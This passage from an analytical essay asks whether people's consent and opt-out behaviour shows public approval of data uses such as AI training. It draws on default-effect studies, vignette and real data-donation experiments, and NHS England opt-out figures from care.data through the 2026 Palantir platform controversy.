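| Defies the default | In | Out | 0% (assumed) |

The 20% who agreed under opt-in went against the default, so they would presumably have stayed in under opt-out. By the same reasoning, the 10% who refused under opt-out would have stayed out under opt-in. The other 70% follow the default, so their behaviour doesn't show what they want. Without further assumptions, support could be anywhere from 20%, if none of them would prefer to contribute, to 90%, if all of them would.

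Of the people who chose consistently, two thirds said yes. That fraction would apply to everyone only if people who follow defaults want the same things as people who do not.

The width of the range is the difference between the two contribution rates, here 90% minus 20%, or 70 points. A default effect of 27 points, the average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found, would leave a range 27 points wide, which is often narrow enough to be useful. A developer who sees the rate under only one default learns much less. From the opt-out group alone, it could conclude only that support is no higher than 90%. When a company changes its default, as Anthropic did in 2025, observers can roughly compare the two defaults if the company publishes both rates and its users before and after the change are similar.

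The last row of the table assumes that no users defy the default by agreeing only when it is no and refusing only when it is yes. Without that assumption, up to 10% of users could be defiers. At that maximum, only 10% would always say yes and nobody would always say no, so the possible range of support would widen to between 10% and 100%.

Defiers probably exist, though there may not be many. In the two datasets where the default backfired, more people must have defied it than followed it, unless the result was a fluke. Lin and Strulov-Shlain saw a similar backlash against low prices. Offering the lower range reduced most people's valuations, but it also raised, from 15.5% to 21.2%, the share who gave extremely high ones or refused to sell at any price.

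Goldin and Reck assume that the default does not affect what people want. This is reasonable for pensions, since few people care how their employer arranged the enrolment form, but it may not hold for AI training. A user who would have agreed to training if asked might refuse because the company switched it on without asking her. She objects to how the company obtains data, so what she wants depends on the default, and her answers do not reflect a single preference. Goldin and Reck also assume that people who choose the same way under both defaults want what they choose. This would be wrong for someone who agrees both times because she mistakenly believes that her conversations never leave her phone.

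Goldin and Reck apply their method to a large American firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Participation was 49.1% under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out. If nobody does the opposite of whatever the default is, 63.2% of employees would have made the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those wanted to enrol. The share of all employees who wanted to enrol is then between 49% and 86%. If some people might do the opposite of the default, the range widens to between 35% and 100%.

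Further assumptions can narrow the range. If employees with the same pay, age, sex and race want the same things whether or not they follow defaults, about 75% of the workforce wanted a pension. If people instead go against the default only when they care enough, the estimate is 69%. These estimates are fairly close, but each depends on an assumption about employees whose choices didn't reveal whether they wanted a pension.

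People who follow defaults also differ systematically from those who don't. The firm's best-paid employees were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than its worst-paid. In the Facebook experiment, Lin and Strulov-Shlain found that younger, poorer and less educated people asked for less money and responded more to how the researchers presented the choice. Counting only deliberate choices would therefore give richer and better educated people extra influence over the result.

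### Comparing purposes

Even a perfect two-default design measures whether people prefer to contribute, which depends on payment and privacy as well as on whether they approve of the application. An observer can isolate the application's effect by changing only what the data are used for and keeping the recipient, data, pay and default the same.

Suppose a research institute asks 3,000 people for ten minutes of voice recordings, offers each of them £10, and uses the same unticked box. It tells a randomly chosen third that the recordings will train a speech aid for stroke patients, another third that they will train a customer service agent, and the rest that they will train a system to identify callers for the police. If 40%, 25% and 10% agree, the fee and the effort cannot explain the differences, because they were the same for everyone. Distrust of the institute cannot explain them either,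 unless people trust it to keep to some of these purposes more than others. The design suits a single-purpose system much better than a general-purpose model, because the institute has to be able to keep to the stated purpose.

The differences still reflect several reasons. Someone might refuse the police system because she thinks the police should not have it, or because she fears it will identify her. Both reasons are responses to the application, but the second is a concern about her own privacy rather than disapproval. Researchers could partly separate the two by adding a version in which the system can never recognise the people who contributed to its training.

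The cookie experiment comes close to comparing purposes. Participants who opened the settings menu could choose among six categories of cookie on the same website, all initially switched off. According to Farronato and colleagues, 83% of those who made a selective choice accepted cookies for preferences and functionality, and only 7% accepted them for selecting and delivering ads. The gap partly reflects personal benefit, because functional cookies make the website work better for the person choosing. Selective choices were also rare, at 3% of the total when the banner displayed every option. More than 60% of participants accepted everything, including advertising. Acceptance of advertising cookies would therefore look very low or quite high depending on which group an observer counted.

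Comparing people's willingness across purposes requires holding the recipient fixed. The same participants were less willing to accept cookies from adult, political and government websites than from shops. An observer who compared a government's request for one purpose with a shop's request for another could easily mistake this difference for a judgment about the purposes.

A ranking can also change with the effort involved. Suppose half the public loves the idea of an AI that translates scripture and the other half objects to it, while everyone mildly approves of a better spam filter. If contributing takes an evening, half the public will help with the scripture project and nobody with the filter, but if it takes one click, everyone will help with the filter. A ranking is more trustworthy if it stays the same at several levels of pay and effort.

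None of this establishes a rate of agreement at which a use becomes legitimate. The 40% who agreed to help stroke patients might become 60% for £50, or 15% if the institute added a long form, without anyone changing their mind about the speech aid. Even 50% has no special meaning, because the institute can move a use across that line by adjusting the fee. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's study, each participant priced several kinds of data under the same conditions, and typically asked for much more for a list of friends than for survey answers. That order is some evidence of what people consider sensitive, even though the default and the price range affected the dollar amounts.

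A use can also rank first only because the alternatives are worse. One remedy is to include reference cases, such as a use that almost everyone accepts and one that almost everyone condemns, and see which the new use resembles. If people are as reluctant to train the police system as a tool for forging signatures, that is a serious warning. But researchers must already know that forging signatures is unacceptable, since they could not learn this from contribution rates.

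## Data donation: what people say they would give and what they give

Comparing people's willingness across purposes is expensive with real data, so most researchers ask about hypothetical requests. In a vignette experiment, participants read short descriptions of a situation, with details the researchers chose at random, and say how they would react. If descriptions that mention advertising get lower average ratings than those that mention medical research, the purpose caused the difference, because the other details vary independently of it.

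The method can test many details cheaply, but it measures only what people say they would do. A few researchers have studied data donation, in which people voluntarily hand over their own data for a stated purpose, by first asking people in a survey whether they would donate and later asking the same people for the data.

### Imaginary requests for chatbot conversations

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 vignettes each. They started from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's drinking, but may not tell the patient's employer. If people think this way about chatbots, they should care a great deal about who receives their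 conversations and why.

In each vignette, someone had shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied: the recipient, its location, the purpose, the topic of the conversations, whether anyone had asked or informed the user, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying details. Participants rated how appropriate and how concerning the sharing was. The average rating for appropriateness was 37.6 out of 100, and the details changed it very little:

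| Change in the vignette | Effect on appropriateness (points) |
|---|---|
| Purpose: training future AI models instead of improving users' experience | −0.4 |
| Purpose: personalising advertising instead | −0.7 |
| Purpose: fighting terrorism instead | −1.4 |
| Purpose: studying AI's risks to society instead | +0.4 |
| Recipient: a big technology company instead of a hospital | +1.3 |
| Recipient: an insurance company instead | +0.3 |
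| User informed of the collection instead of asked for consent | −0.4 |
| User not informed instead | −4.2 |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.4 |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 |

The effects of purpose and recipient are too small to distinguish from chance, and the estimates are fairly precise. The margin of error for advertising is about 2.3 points, so participants on average rated advertising at most about 3 points less appropriate than improving the user experience. The last three changes in the table had small but detectable effects. Participants rated informing users about as appropriate as asking for their consent, perhaps because they read that users had been asked but not whether users had agreed.

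Taken at face value, this counts against the proposal to infer legitimacy from willingness. If people react the same way to advertising and to research on AI's risks, their reactions cannot show which application they find legitimate.

The design of Tran and colleagues' vignette study gives reasons for caution about its result. The vignettes combined details freely, so some participants read about a hospital that wanted to personalise advertising or an insurance company that was fighting terrorism. People might accept a mental health assessment from a hospital but reject one from an insurer, and these reactions could cancel out in an average. The study did not report whether the effect of a purpose depended on the recipient. Participants also had to track seven details in each of 30 similar paragraphs, and some may have settled on a general answer after the first few.

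People may also use the recipient's identity mainly to guess how it will treat their data. In *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data*, Wang, De Viti and colleagues asked 494 Americans whether they would donate their medical records to help develop a treatment for a chronic disease. When the request mentioned no safeguards, 89% were willing to donate to a non-profit. Participants expected non-profits to protect their data better than companies would, but stating one safeguard, such as anonymity or a limit on use, raised their expectations of companies almost to the same level. Tran and colleagues described the safeguards in every vignette, so their participants had less need to guess.

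If this explanation is right, some people who seem to distrust companies are assuming that safeguards are missing. A company could then gain acceptance by promising safeguards, whether or not it kept the promise. Wang and colleagues call this risk "privacy washing".

### Why training did not put people off

In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked whether people would join a study in which they talk to a chatbot. They combined seven details into 864 possible study designs and showed 12 to each of 157 Americans, who said they would join 61.4% of those they saw. Anonymity had by far the strongest effect. Participants were also more willing to talk about films than about medical problems, and less willing if the researchers would keep the data indefinitely rather than for two months.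 Whether the chatbot was ChatGPT or a model from the US National Science Foundation made no detectable difference.

Participants were no less willing to join if their data would be used for training, and they were more willing if it would help tailor the model's answers to their needs than if nobody would train on it. They also rated training that improved the model's accuracy as more appropriate than no training.

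However, participants who read that nobody would train on their data also read that the researchers could reuse it for other purposes, so the comparison was not between training and leaving the data alone. Ruling out training lowered willingness mainly when the researchers would keep the data indefinitely and share it with other researchers and industry partners. In that version, the alternative to training was indefinite storage for unspecified uses, and participants may have preferred to know at least one way their data would be used.

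This experiment conflicts less with the one on ChatGPT conversations than it seems to. Neither found that training made people less accepting or that the recipient mattered. The main difference is the decision participants faced. Someone who joins a future study can avoid mentioning anything private, and may enjoy taking part. Tran and colleagues asked about conversations people had already had, when it was too late to avoid mentioning anything embarrassing. Of their participants, 47% had used ChatGPT for advice on health or wellness.

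Alzughbi and colleagues also collected evidence on whether willingness measures legitimacy. Participants rated each study for comfort, usefulness, safety, trust and appropriateness. Appropriateness is the closest of these to legitimacy, but it had no detectable effect on whether participants would take part once the analysis controlled for the other four ratings. Comfort was the best predictor. The five ratings probably overlap too much to separate cleanly, but willingness seems to depend more on how people would feel about taking part than on whether they think the use is appropriate.

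### Benefits to society

If willingness reflects legitimacy, people should be more willing to contribute to a project that does more good. Hillebrand and Hornuf tested this in *The Social Dilemma of Big Data* (2021) with 1,696 Americans from a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants imagined uploading personal data to a database for a smart assistant, which would help its users live either more healthily or in a more environmentally friendly way. Each participant read about one level of benefit and one level of risk that the data would leak. For example, the environmental assistant would cut each user's carbon dioxide emissions by 10%, 30% or 50%.

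The stated risk affected willingness, which averaged 57.6 on a scale from 1 to 100 when the risk was 0.001%, and between 52 and 53 when it was 10% or 20%. Participants seem to have distinguished only between almost no risk and some risk, since doubling the risk from 10% to 20% made no difference. The description equated 0.001% with one person in 1,000, which is 0.1%. The size of the benefit had no detectable effect, and people were about as willing to help the environmental assistant as the health one.

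Hillebrand and Hornuf's result on benefits is hard to interpret because, in a follow-up question, participants who had read about a large benefit rated the assistant's impact no higher than those who had read about a small one. A person who sees only one figure may not know whether a 30% cut is large. The experiment therefore cannot show how people respond to a difference in benefit that they notice.

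A randomly chosen group of participants compared possible recipients directly by dividing 100 points of willingness among three organisations that might run the database. On average they gave 33.8 to a federal agency, 33.1 to an Ivy League university and 29.5 to a large technology company. The company therefore received slightly less than the 33.3 points an indifferent participant would have given each organisation. Participants considered the company the most skilled of the three but the least trustworthy.

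In a preregistered experiment on a representative British sample, Hartl and Schnurr (2025, *Encouraging Data Donations*) found that people were more willing to donate data when the request emphasised immediate benefits to society. People were less willing when it asked for broad consent, which covers a wide range of uses instead of a single project. Information about what other people do had no significant effect.

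The results are compatible because the American experiment varied the size of the benefit, while the British one emphasised how soon it would arrive. People may respond more to a benefit they can picture than to a percentage.

The finding about broad consent matters more for AI because a developer of general-purpose models can hardly ask for narrower consent. Some people who refuse may object to the breadth of the request rather than to any particular application.

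Earlier evidence also suggests that people want to know what their data are for. Skatova and Goulding (2019), in *Psychology of personal data donation*, asked 1,300 people recruited through British university mailing lists whether they would donate supermarket loyalty card data for health research. Over half said they would. A sense of social duty predicted willingness most strongly. People who cared more about understanding the purpose were also more willing, while those with self-serving motives were less willing. If people acted on reasons like duty and interest in the purpose, their willingness would be informative about legitimacy.

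### The same people nine months later

Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, checked whether people who say they would share their data do so. In May 2022, 1,000 members of a Hungarian survey panel each read 12 vignettes about imaginary studies that needed their social media data, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to take part. The vignettes varied which platforms the data came from, what the researchers would leave out, how long the task took, the payment, and whether participants would receive a report.

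About nine months later, the researchers invited the same people to a real study. This analysis covers 769 of them, who were still on the panel, used Facebook regularly and had a Google account. To take part, they had to read a detailed description, consent, download their archives from Google and Facebook, and upload the files to the project's website. They then had to complete a questionnaire that took about half an hour.

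62% consented and 21% donated their data. The table shows where people stopped and how willing they had said they would be. The willingness scores are averages for the vignettes that offered 10,000 forints (about €25), the closest to the real request.

| Last step reached | Share of those invited | Average stated willingness (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not open the study's website | 19% | 4.4 |
| Opened it but did not view the consent form | 7% | 3.5 |
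| Stopped at the consent form | 13% | 3.6 |
| Consented but did not start uploading | 17% | 4.9 |
| Started uploading but did not finish | 24% | 5.4 |
| Donated | 21% | 7.2 |

Stated willingness did predict donation to some extent. The correlation between a person's willingness score and whether they donated was 0.28, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Squared, this means the scores account for about 8% of the variation in who donated. Even among people who had given themselves a 10, only about 35% donated, compared with about 8% of those who had given themselves a 0.

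Several things could have weakened the association. During the nine-month delay, people could have changed their minds or become busy. The real invitation also contained much more information than the vignettes. It required both Google and Facebook data and made other platforms optional, a combination no vignette had described. Kmetty and Stefkovics cite an earlier study by Keusch and colleagues that made its request immediately after the survey. About 80% of participants were willing to donate Facebook data, but only about a third completed the donation, so delay cannot fully explain the gap.

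### Different predictors for words and deeds

The Hungarian results suggest that the kinds of people who say they would donate data differ from the kinds who do. If so, researchers can't correct for the low donation rate simply by scaling down the survey figures.

Openness to experience, a personality trait, strongly predicted how willing people said they were to donate data. The estimated chance of a high willingness score rose from below 20% for the least open people to above 65% for the most open. But openness had no detectable effect on whether people later consented or donated. Perhaps people who like to think of themselves as open also like to describe themselves as generous with data.

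Education did not predict how willing people said they were to donate, but the estimated chance of donating was below 10% for those with the least education and above 30% for university graduates. The chance of donating also fell by about 3 percentage points with each decade of age. Wealthier people said they were less willing but were about as likely as others to donate.

The most likely reason for the education gap is the difficulty of the task. Participants had to request archives in the right format from two companies, which often change their websites, and then upload them. Interest in technology, as measured by a survey question, did not predict who managed this, but interest is different from skill. Someone who wanted to help but gave up at the download page would look the same in the final data as someone who objected to the research.

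Differences in who donates can make donations a misleading measure of public approval. In a town with equal numbers of graduates and people with the least education, at least three graduates would donate for every donor from the other group. Yet the two groups said they were about equally willing to donate, so an observer who saw only the donations might wrongly conclude that less educated people disapproved.

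Worry that technology companies collect too much data did predict both what people said they would give and what they gave. A one-point increase on the scale measuring this worry lowered the chance of a high willingness score in the survey by 13 percentage points, and the chances of consenting and donating by about 7 points each. So donations contain some information about attitudes, although this worry concerns data collection in general and not any particular application.

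A British comparison had a similar outcome with a simpler task. *Consent to sharing shopping data for health research*, by Burgess, Taylor and colleagues, draws on a long-running study of parents and children. In a 2018 survey from that study, 60.7% of participants said they were willing to share their shopping records. In 2023 its researchers invited 6,170 people to do so by providing their loyalty card details, and 511 (about 8%) consented.

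The fall from 61% to 8% exaggerates the gap, because 61% is a share of those who answered the survey, while 8% is a share of everyone invited to donate. Of the 9,230 people who received the 2018 survey, at most 2,142 (23%) said they were willing, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 8%.

People who had said they were willing to donate their data had 1.48 times the odds of later consenting, compared with those who had said they were unwilling. For example, if 8% of the unwilling consented, about 11% of the willing would. This is a weak prediction, though Burgess and colleagues reasonably call it meaningful. A list of future donors based on the survey answers would be wrong about most of the people on it.

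### A donation that participants believed was real

Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, ran an experiment that falls between a vignette and a real donation. Swiss residents put two or three questions about upcoming referendums to a chatbot based on Apertus, an open-source language model from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. They then decided whether to donate the anonymised conversation to help train the model. Such questions can reveal a person's politics, so the data were potentially sensitive.

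The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The first saw a short text and a choice between donating and declining. The second also saw a label, similar to a food nutrition label, that described where the model came from and how it protected data. The third saw a dashboard on which they had to choose what to share, for which purposes, where to store it and for how long. The fourth saw both the label and the dashboard.

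Of the 205 participants in the analysis, 188 (91.7%) agreed to donate. The researchers only simulated the donation, and the system never stored the conversations. Participants did not learn this until after they had decided, so their answers are better evidence than answers about a hypothetical study. They are weaker evidence than the Hungarian donations, because agreeing took a single click.

The two studies look more similar when compared at the consent step. About 83% of the Hungarians who reached the consent form accepted it, close to the Swiss figure, but only about a third of those who accepted went on to donate. Swiss participants might have dropped out at a similar rate if they had needed to find and upload old conversations.

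Neither the label nor the dashboard had a detectable effect on the decision. Donation rates in the four groups ranged from 90.0% to 93.3%. Wildemann and Ambach report strong evidence that the label had no effect and moderate evidence that the dashboard had none. This probably overstates the evidence, because their calculation starts by treating every donation rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which makes a small difference look like no difference. The rate was 93.1% with the dashboard and 90.3% without it, and a standard margin of error allows for anything from a decrease of about 5 percentage points to an increase of about 10.

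The experiment also had a ceiling effect. Since 90% of people agreed without any additions, even a perfect dashboard could have raised the rate by only 10 percentage points. People who saw the label did not feel significantly better informed than those who did not see it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a label that people found informative would change their decisions, or whether a dashboard would help a company that they distrusted.

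The sample may also have raised the rate. Wildemann and Ambach recruited about half of it through LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts, and almost half of all participants had a university degree. But people from the commercial panel were just as willing, at 92.9%, so personal contacts cannot account for the result. The analysis leaves out 79 people who did not finish the final survey. If all of them had refused, which is unlikely, the rate would have been 66%. The request came from an academic project that supported Swiss democracy, and some participants may have felt that refusing would be rude.

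In Switzerland, as in Hungary, more educated and younger participants were more likely to donate. Technical difficulty cannot explain the Swiss result, because everyone had the same button, so education may also affect how people feel about such requests. This finding is tentative because there were only 17 refusals to analyse.

### What a single yes left out

Of the 102 people who used the dashboard, 67.6% allowed only academic research, 59.8% wanted the project to delete their data once it had served its purpose, and 47.1% accepted only Swiss servers. They were less protective of the content itself, since 73.5% offered the full conversation.

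Seven of the 102 then declined to donate. Even if all seven had chosen academic use only, 62 of the 95 donors (65%) had also chosen it and so had not agreed to commercial use.

Because the researchers assigned participants at random, the people without a dashboard presumably had similar preferences to those with one. They could only accept or decline, and about 90% accepted. Many of them would probably have ruled out commercial use if given the option, so the acceptance rate alone is not good evidence that the public was happy to train Apertus for any purpose.

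It is hard to know how strongly participants held these preferences. Restricting a donation took no more effort than leaving it open, and everyone had to answer all four questions to continue. Some may have picked the cautious option because it was there. If the project had explained that it could not use their data under those conditions, some might have relaxed the conditions and others withdrawn.

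If a donor reserves a conversation for academic research, training an open-source model on it could break her condition, because companies can usually download such a model and build products with it. The developer could leave out restricted conversations, release a separate model for researchers, or ask donors again for permission. If it ignored the restriction and counted her as a supporter, it would be claiming broader agreement than she gave.

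The donors' reasons also show that agreeing to donate can mean different things. Wildemann and Ambach sorted 120 written explanations by theme. About 22% mentioned improving AI or the chatbot, 18% democracy or civic purposes, and 17% support for research. Another 17% said that the conversation contained nothing personal. Someone who gives that last reason may have no opinion of the project, and might refuse to give the same project a conversation about her divorce.

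### Whether purpose still matters when the data are real

None of these experiments randomly varied the purpose of a real donation. The Hungarian vignettes kept the purpose the same, and everyone later received the same kind of invitation. Wildemann and Ambach let people choose among purposes but did not collect the data. The evidence that people who give real data care about its use is therefore indirect.

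Even when fewer people donate their data than say they would, surveys can still show which uses people prefer. Suppose 60% of people say they would give their data to a cancer project and 40% to an advertiser, but only 15% and 10% actually do. The survey would have overstated both figures but given the correct order and the correct ratio between them. Kmetty and Stefkovics accept that the effects of changing a request might carry over from stated willingness to actual donation in this way, and they call for experiments to test it.

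People may care what their data is used for but show it only when a choice draws their attention to the purpose. The Swiss participants believed their choices were real, and most of them distinguished between academic and commercial use. In Farronato and colleagues' cookie experiment, people who made selective choices preferred functional cookies to advertising ones. In both studies, people could see several purposes side by side and choose between them with a few clicks. Tran and colleagues' participants judged one purpose at a time, and the purpose made almost no difference.

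The effect on real donations could still be small. In Hungary, the donation rate was about 27 percentage points higher among people with a score of 10 than among those with a score of 0. If a better purpose raised everyone's score by two points, and behaviour changed as much as the existing differences between people suggest, donations would rise by about 5 percentage points, from 21% to 26%. To detect such a change reliably, researchers would need nearly 1,000 people for each purpose, which is more than the entire Hungarian sample.

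An experiment that varied the purpose of the donation would be easier to justify than one that varied the risk of a leak. Hillebrand and Hornuf point out that they could not ethically have exposed people's real data to a 20% risk. Varying the purpose is honest as long as the researchers use each donation as promised. Researchers would learn most by asking for data that people care about and making it very easy to send, so that those who declined would mostly be reacting to the request rather than the effort of downloading the data.

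## Health research: consent rates and opt-out registers

Since 2014, England's National Health Service (NHS) has announced several plans for using patients' records, with different purposes and suppliers, and has counted how many patients refused. This is fairly close to an unplanned experiment in how the purpose of a real request for data affects refusals.

Health has the longest record of people refusing to let their data be used. Medical researchers normally have to state their purpose and get an ethics committee's approval before they can use anyone's records, so people know fairly well what they are agreeing to or refusing. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* gives weekly opt-out counts from May 2021, and an older series goes back to July 2018.

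### What each choice covers

Researchers can ask for consent to a single study or for broad consent to future research. The half a million volunteers in UK Biobank, a large collection of genetic and medical data, gave broad consent between 2006 and 2010. Their agreement shows that they trusted the institution, but it shows little about what they think of AI, because most current AI methods did not exist then.

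England also has two opt-outs for people whom no researcher has asked for consent. Patients register a Type 1 opt-out with their family doctor (GP). The National Data Opt-out, introduced in 2018, covers the country's whole health service.

| Choice | What it decides | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Study-specific consent | Whether one named study may use a person's data | Later studies, for which researchers normally have to ask again |
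| Broad consent | Whether a range of future studies may use the data | Individual projects, since the person can usually only stay in or withdraw |
| Type 1 opt-out | Whether a GP practice may share confidential records for purposes other than the patient's own care | Records that hospitals hold |
| National Data Opt-out | Whether health bodies may use confidential information for research and planning | The patient's own care, anonymous information, studies she has agreed to, legal duties and some public-interest exemptions |

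The UK Health Security Agency's *Approval standards and guidelines* allows researchers to use the records of someone on the national opt-out register if she has consented to their particular purpose. Being on the register is therefore not a refusal of all research. She could reject NHS-wide sharing, for example, and still give breast cancer researchers all the records they request.

The register does not keep a patient out of all the research she might object to. According to Nuffield Trust's *Questions of trust*, the opt-out does not apply to anonymous information. It also applies from registration onwards. Once a patient registers either opt-out, CPRD, a research database of GP records, receives no new data about her, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Medical Records*, a ministerial answer.

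### Support for companies and for AI

The most recent evidence on companies and AI comes from surveys of support rather than consent forms. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,279 UK adults, in which 45% supported using patient data for research and 43% for planning services, but only 35% for developing AI and digital tools. About half supported NHS partnerships with universities and research organisations, compared with 42% for pharmaceutical companies and 35% for technology companies.

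The margin of error on each figure is about 3 percentage points, so the gaps are probably real. They don't show whether people object to AI itself or to technology companies, because someone who reads "AI" may picture a technology company. A survey could separate the two objections by asking about a hospital that builds its own AI tool and a technology company that runs an ordinary clinical study.

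Low support also does not mean people would refuse. In the same survey, 89% were comfortable with their own data being used, although 49% said it depended on the situation. People who did not express support for AI tools may have had no opinion.

### Care.data

Care.data was a plan to extract records from GP practices across England for planning, research and other purposes unless patients objected. NHS England suspended it in 2014 after doctors and privacy campaigners criticised it, and closed it in 2016.

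Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, argue that the scheme had legal authority but lacked a social licence for three reasons. Its organisers gave people poor grounds for trusting them, it broke the traditional expectation that GPs keep patients' confidences, and it was unclear whether it would serve the public good. None of these is an objection to medical research itself.

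Someone could have checked for all three defects before anyone protested, so the protests are not the only evidence that the licence was missing, and the explanation is not circular. But the analysis covers a single failed scheme, and schemes that nobody noticed might have the same defects.

medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026), a briefing by a campaign group for medical privacy, collects the early counts. By 2016 practices had recorded 1,461,877 Type 1 opt-outs, or 2.59% of patients, and 1,228,832 people (2.2%) had the forerunner of the national one. A single form covered both opt-outs and the whole family, so some of these patients had not made the decision themselves.

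In 2018 the NHS wrote to people who held the older opt-out to tell them it had become a National Data Opt-out. medConfidential cites this letter to dispute a claim that GPs had opted patients out without telling them. It argues that if this had happened often, many people would have reversed the choice after receiving the letter, but the number of opt-outs kept rising. This is weak evidence, because people who did nothing may not have read the letter.

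### The 2021 GP data plan

On 12 May 2021 the government launched General Practice Data for Planning and Research, which would have put GP records from across England into one database, with codes in place of names. Academic and commercial organisations would have had access. Patients initially had until 23 June to opt out.

Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, used official counts to trace the reaction. Between the end of May and the end of June, national opt-outs rose from 1,683,420 to 3,023,282, or from 2.77% to 4.97% of patients registered with a GP. By 1 November the rate was 5.39%.

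The increase was uneven. The rate more than doubled among people in their forties, from 2.89% to 6.04%. Women had a higher rate than men both before and after (5.53% against 4.41% at the end of June). Rates ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham and had no clear relationship with how poor an area was. In the Hungarian data donations, by contrast, education strongly predicted who took part. However, area figures can hide differences between individuals.

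The government put the plan on hold. It promised in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Secretary of State letter to general practice* that the database would always reflect patients' current choices, and it postponed abolishing Type 1 opt-outs.

A year earlier, the NHS had collected GP records into another national dataset, only for pandemic planning and research. Patients could keep their records out with a Type 1 opt-out, but medConfidential reports that effectively nobody did. The data and the recipient were much the same, so the difference in opt-outs suggests people accepted the narrower purpose more readily. The comparison is far from clean, because the pandemic was an emergency and the 2021 plan came with a deadline and a campaign urging people to opt out.

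Many people in 2021 also seem to have used the wrong opt-out. The Type 1 opt-out is the one that keeps GP records inside the practice. Its rate rose only from 2.59% in 2016 to 3.3% in March 2025, while the national opt-out rate more than doubled. According to medConfidential, the NHS clearly directed people only to the national opt-out. The paper form required for Type 1 probably contributed too, since patients could register a national opt-out online. NHS England's *What we discovered when designing an opt out service* describes how these forms overwhelmed practices and created a backlog.

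The way GP practices register patients may also affect the Type 1 count. medConfidential says that fewer than ten practices account for 10% of all Type 1 opt-outs in England, which would be about 200,000 patients. It thinks these practices mostly ask new patients directly whether they want to opt out, and that some may have recorded a refusal as the safe option when the national registration form did not ask.

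Refusals can affect research even if the rate is low. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of 10 million adults with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer. The chance falls to 78% if 5% of people opt out at random, and to 71% if 20% do. Bias is a more serious risk than a smaller sample. If people with anxiety and people with the cancer are both unusually likely to opt out, a study could find a false link between the two.

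medConfidential replies that researchers have never demonstrated material harm from opt-outs, despite having every reason to publicise it. That is a fair point about the loss of numbers, which is small at 5%. It is less persuasive about bias, because researchers cannot examine the records of people who have left.

### The rise of 2026

In November 2023 NHS England gave a contract for its Federated Data Platform to a group of companies led by Palantir, an American data-analysis firm. The platform connects records that NHS organisations hold in separate systems, so that a hospital can, for example, schedule operations or discharge patients sooner. Campaigners object to Palantir's work for the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement.

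On 21 August 2026, James Frith, the minister for health innovation, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons health committee about the reaction. The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* reports that he counted about 20,000 extra national opt-outs when the NHS announced the platform and about 60,000 more in the four months before his letter.

The official denominator is the number of living patients registered with a GP practice, which was 60.9 million in June 2021. The Next Web divides by England's population of about 57 million instead, but the rise is about 0.1 percentage points with either denominator.

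| Episode | Extra national opt-outs | Change in the rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GP data plan, June 2021 | 1,339,862 | 2.2 |
| Announcement of the platform, 2023 | About 20,000 | About 0.03 |
| Four months to August 2026 | About 60,000 | About 0.1 |

NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* gives 3,619,104 opt-outs and a rate of 5.40% for November 2024. Dividing the first figure by the second implies 67 million patients, but this may be misleading, probably because the register keeps people's choices after they die, while the rate covers only living patients.

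Frith's letter used the 2021 surge for comparison and described it as a rise in the opt-out rate from below 1% to above 5%. But official counts put the rate at 2.77% just before the surge. The GP data plan roughly doubled the number of refusals, while his figures imply at least a fivefold increase.

Frith worried that mistrust of Palantir could make people less willing to share data, but he attributed the 60,000 opt-outs to media interest. Palantir coverage in mid-2026 appears to explain only part of the rise in the national opt-out rate, which was 5.39% in November 2021, 5.40% in November 2024 and 5.62% by 31 May 2026. Even if all 60,000 people had opted out by the end of May, they would account for less than half of the increase after November 2024.

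The tracker gives some support to the Palantir explanation. Among the third of respondents who remembered news stories about the company, 41% said the stories made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said they did not. A minority said they were more likely to opt out because of stories about UK Biobank or a new single patient record. Yet the Palantir stories had little overall effect on support for using patient data, since 35% said the stories made them more supportive and 33% said they did not.

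One would expect this pattern if people objected to a supplier but still approved of the uses. But few acted on their objection. About 14% of all respondents both remembered the stories and said they were more likely to opt out, a share more than a hundred times the increase in the register.

### Whether the opt-out covers the platform

According to specific statements about the platform, patients cannot currently use opt-outs to avoid it, though the reasons given differ. A less specific, undated ministerial answer from the Department of Health and Social Care says that opt-outs will apply to the platform "where applicable", which could suggest that patients can use them this way.

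NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform privacy notice*, last edited in March 2024, gives separate reasons why the opt-out does not apply to the two parts of the platform. Hospitals and regional boards use confidential information only for patients' direct care, which the opt-out never covers. NHS England's national part processes no confidential information that the opt-out covers. Smyth, then a health minister, gave Parliament much the same explanation in July 2025 (*NHS*, 2025).

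The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) was more cautious in June 2026, when it told an MP that the opt-out "does not currently apply" and that direct care was the reason "in most cases". The same month, the National Data Guardian (2026), an independent adviser on health data, said in a statement that the NHS used the platform solely to support care. She deleted that passage in July because it was outside the statement's scope and might have caused confusion.

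Powell's briefing for MPs, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (2026), lists local and national planning among the platform's functions, so direct care cannot be the whole reason for excluding the opt-out. For national planning, the argument for excluding it depends on NHS organisations removing names and NHS numbers before they share the data.

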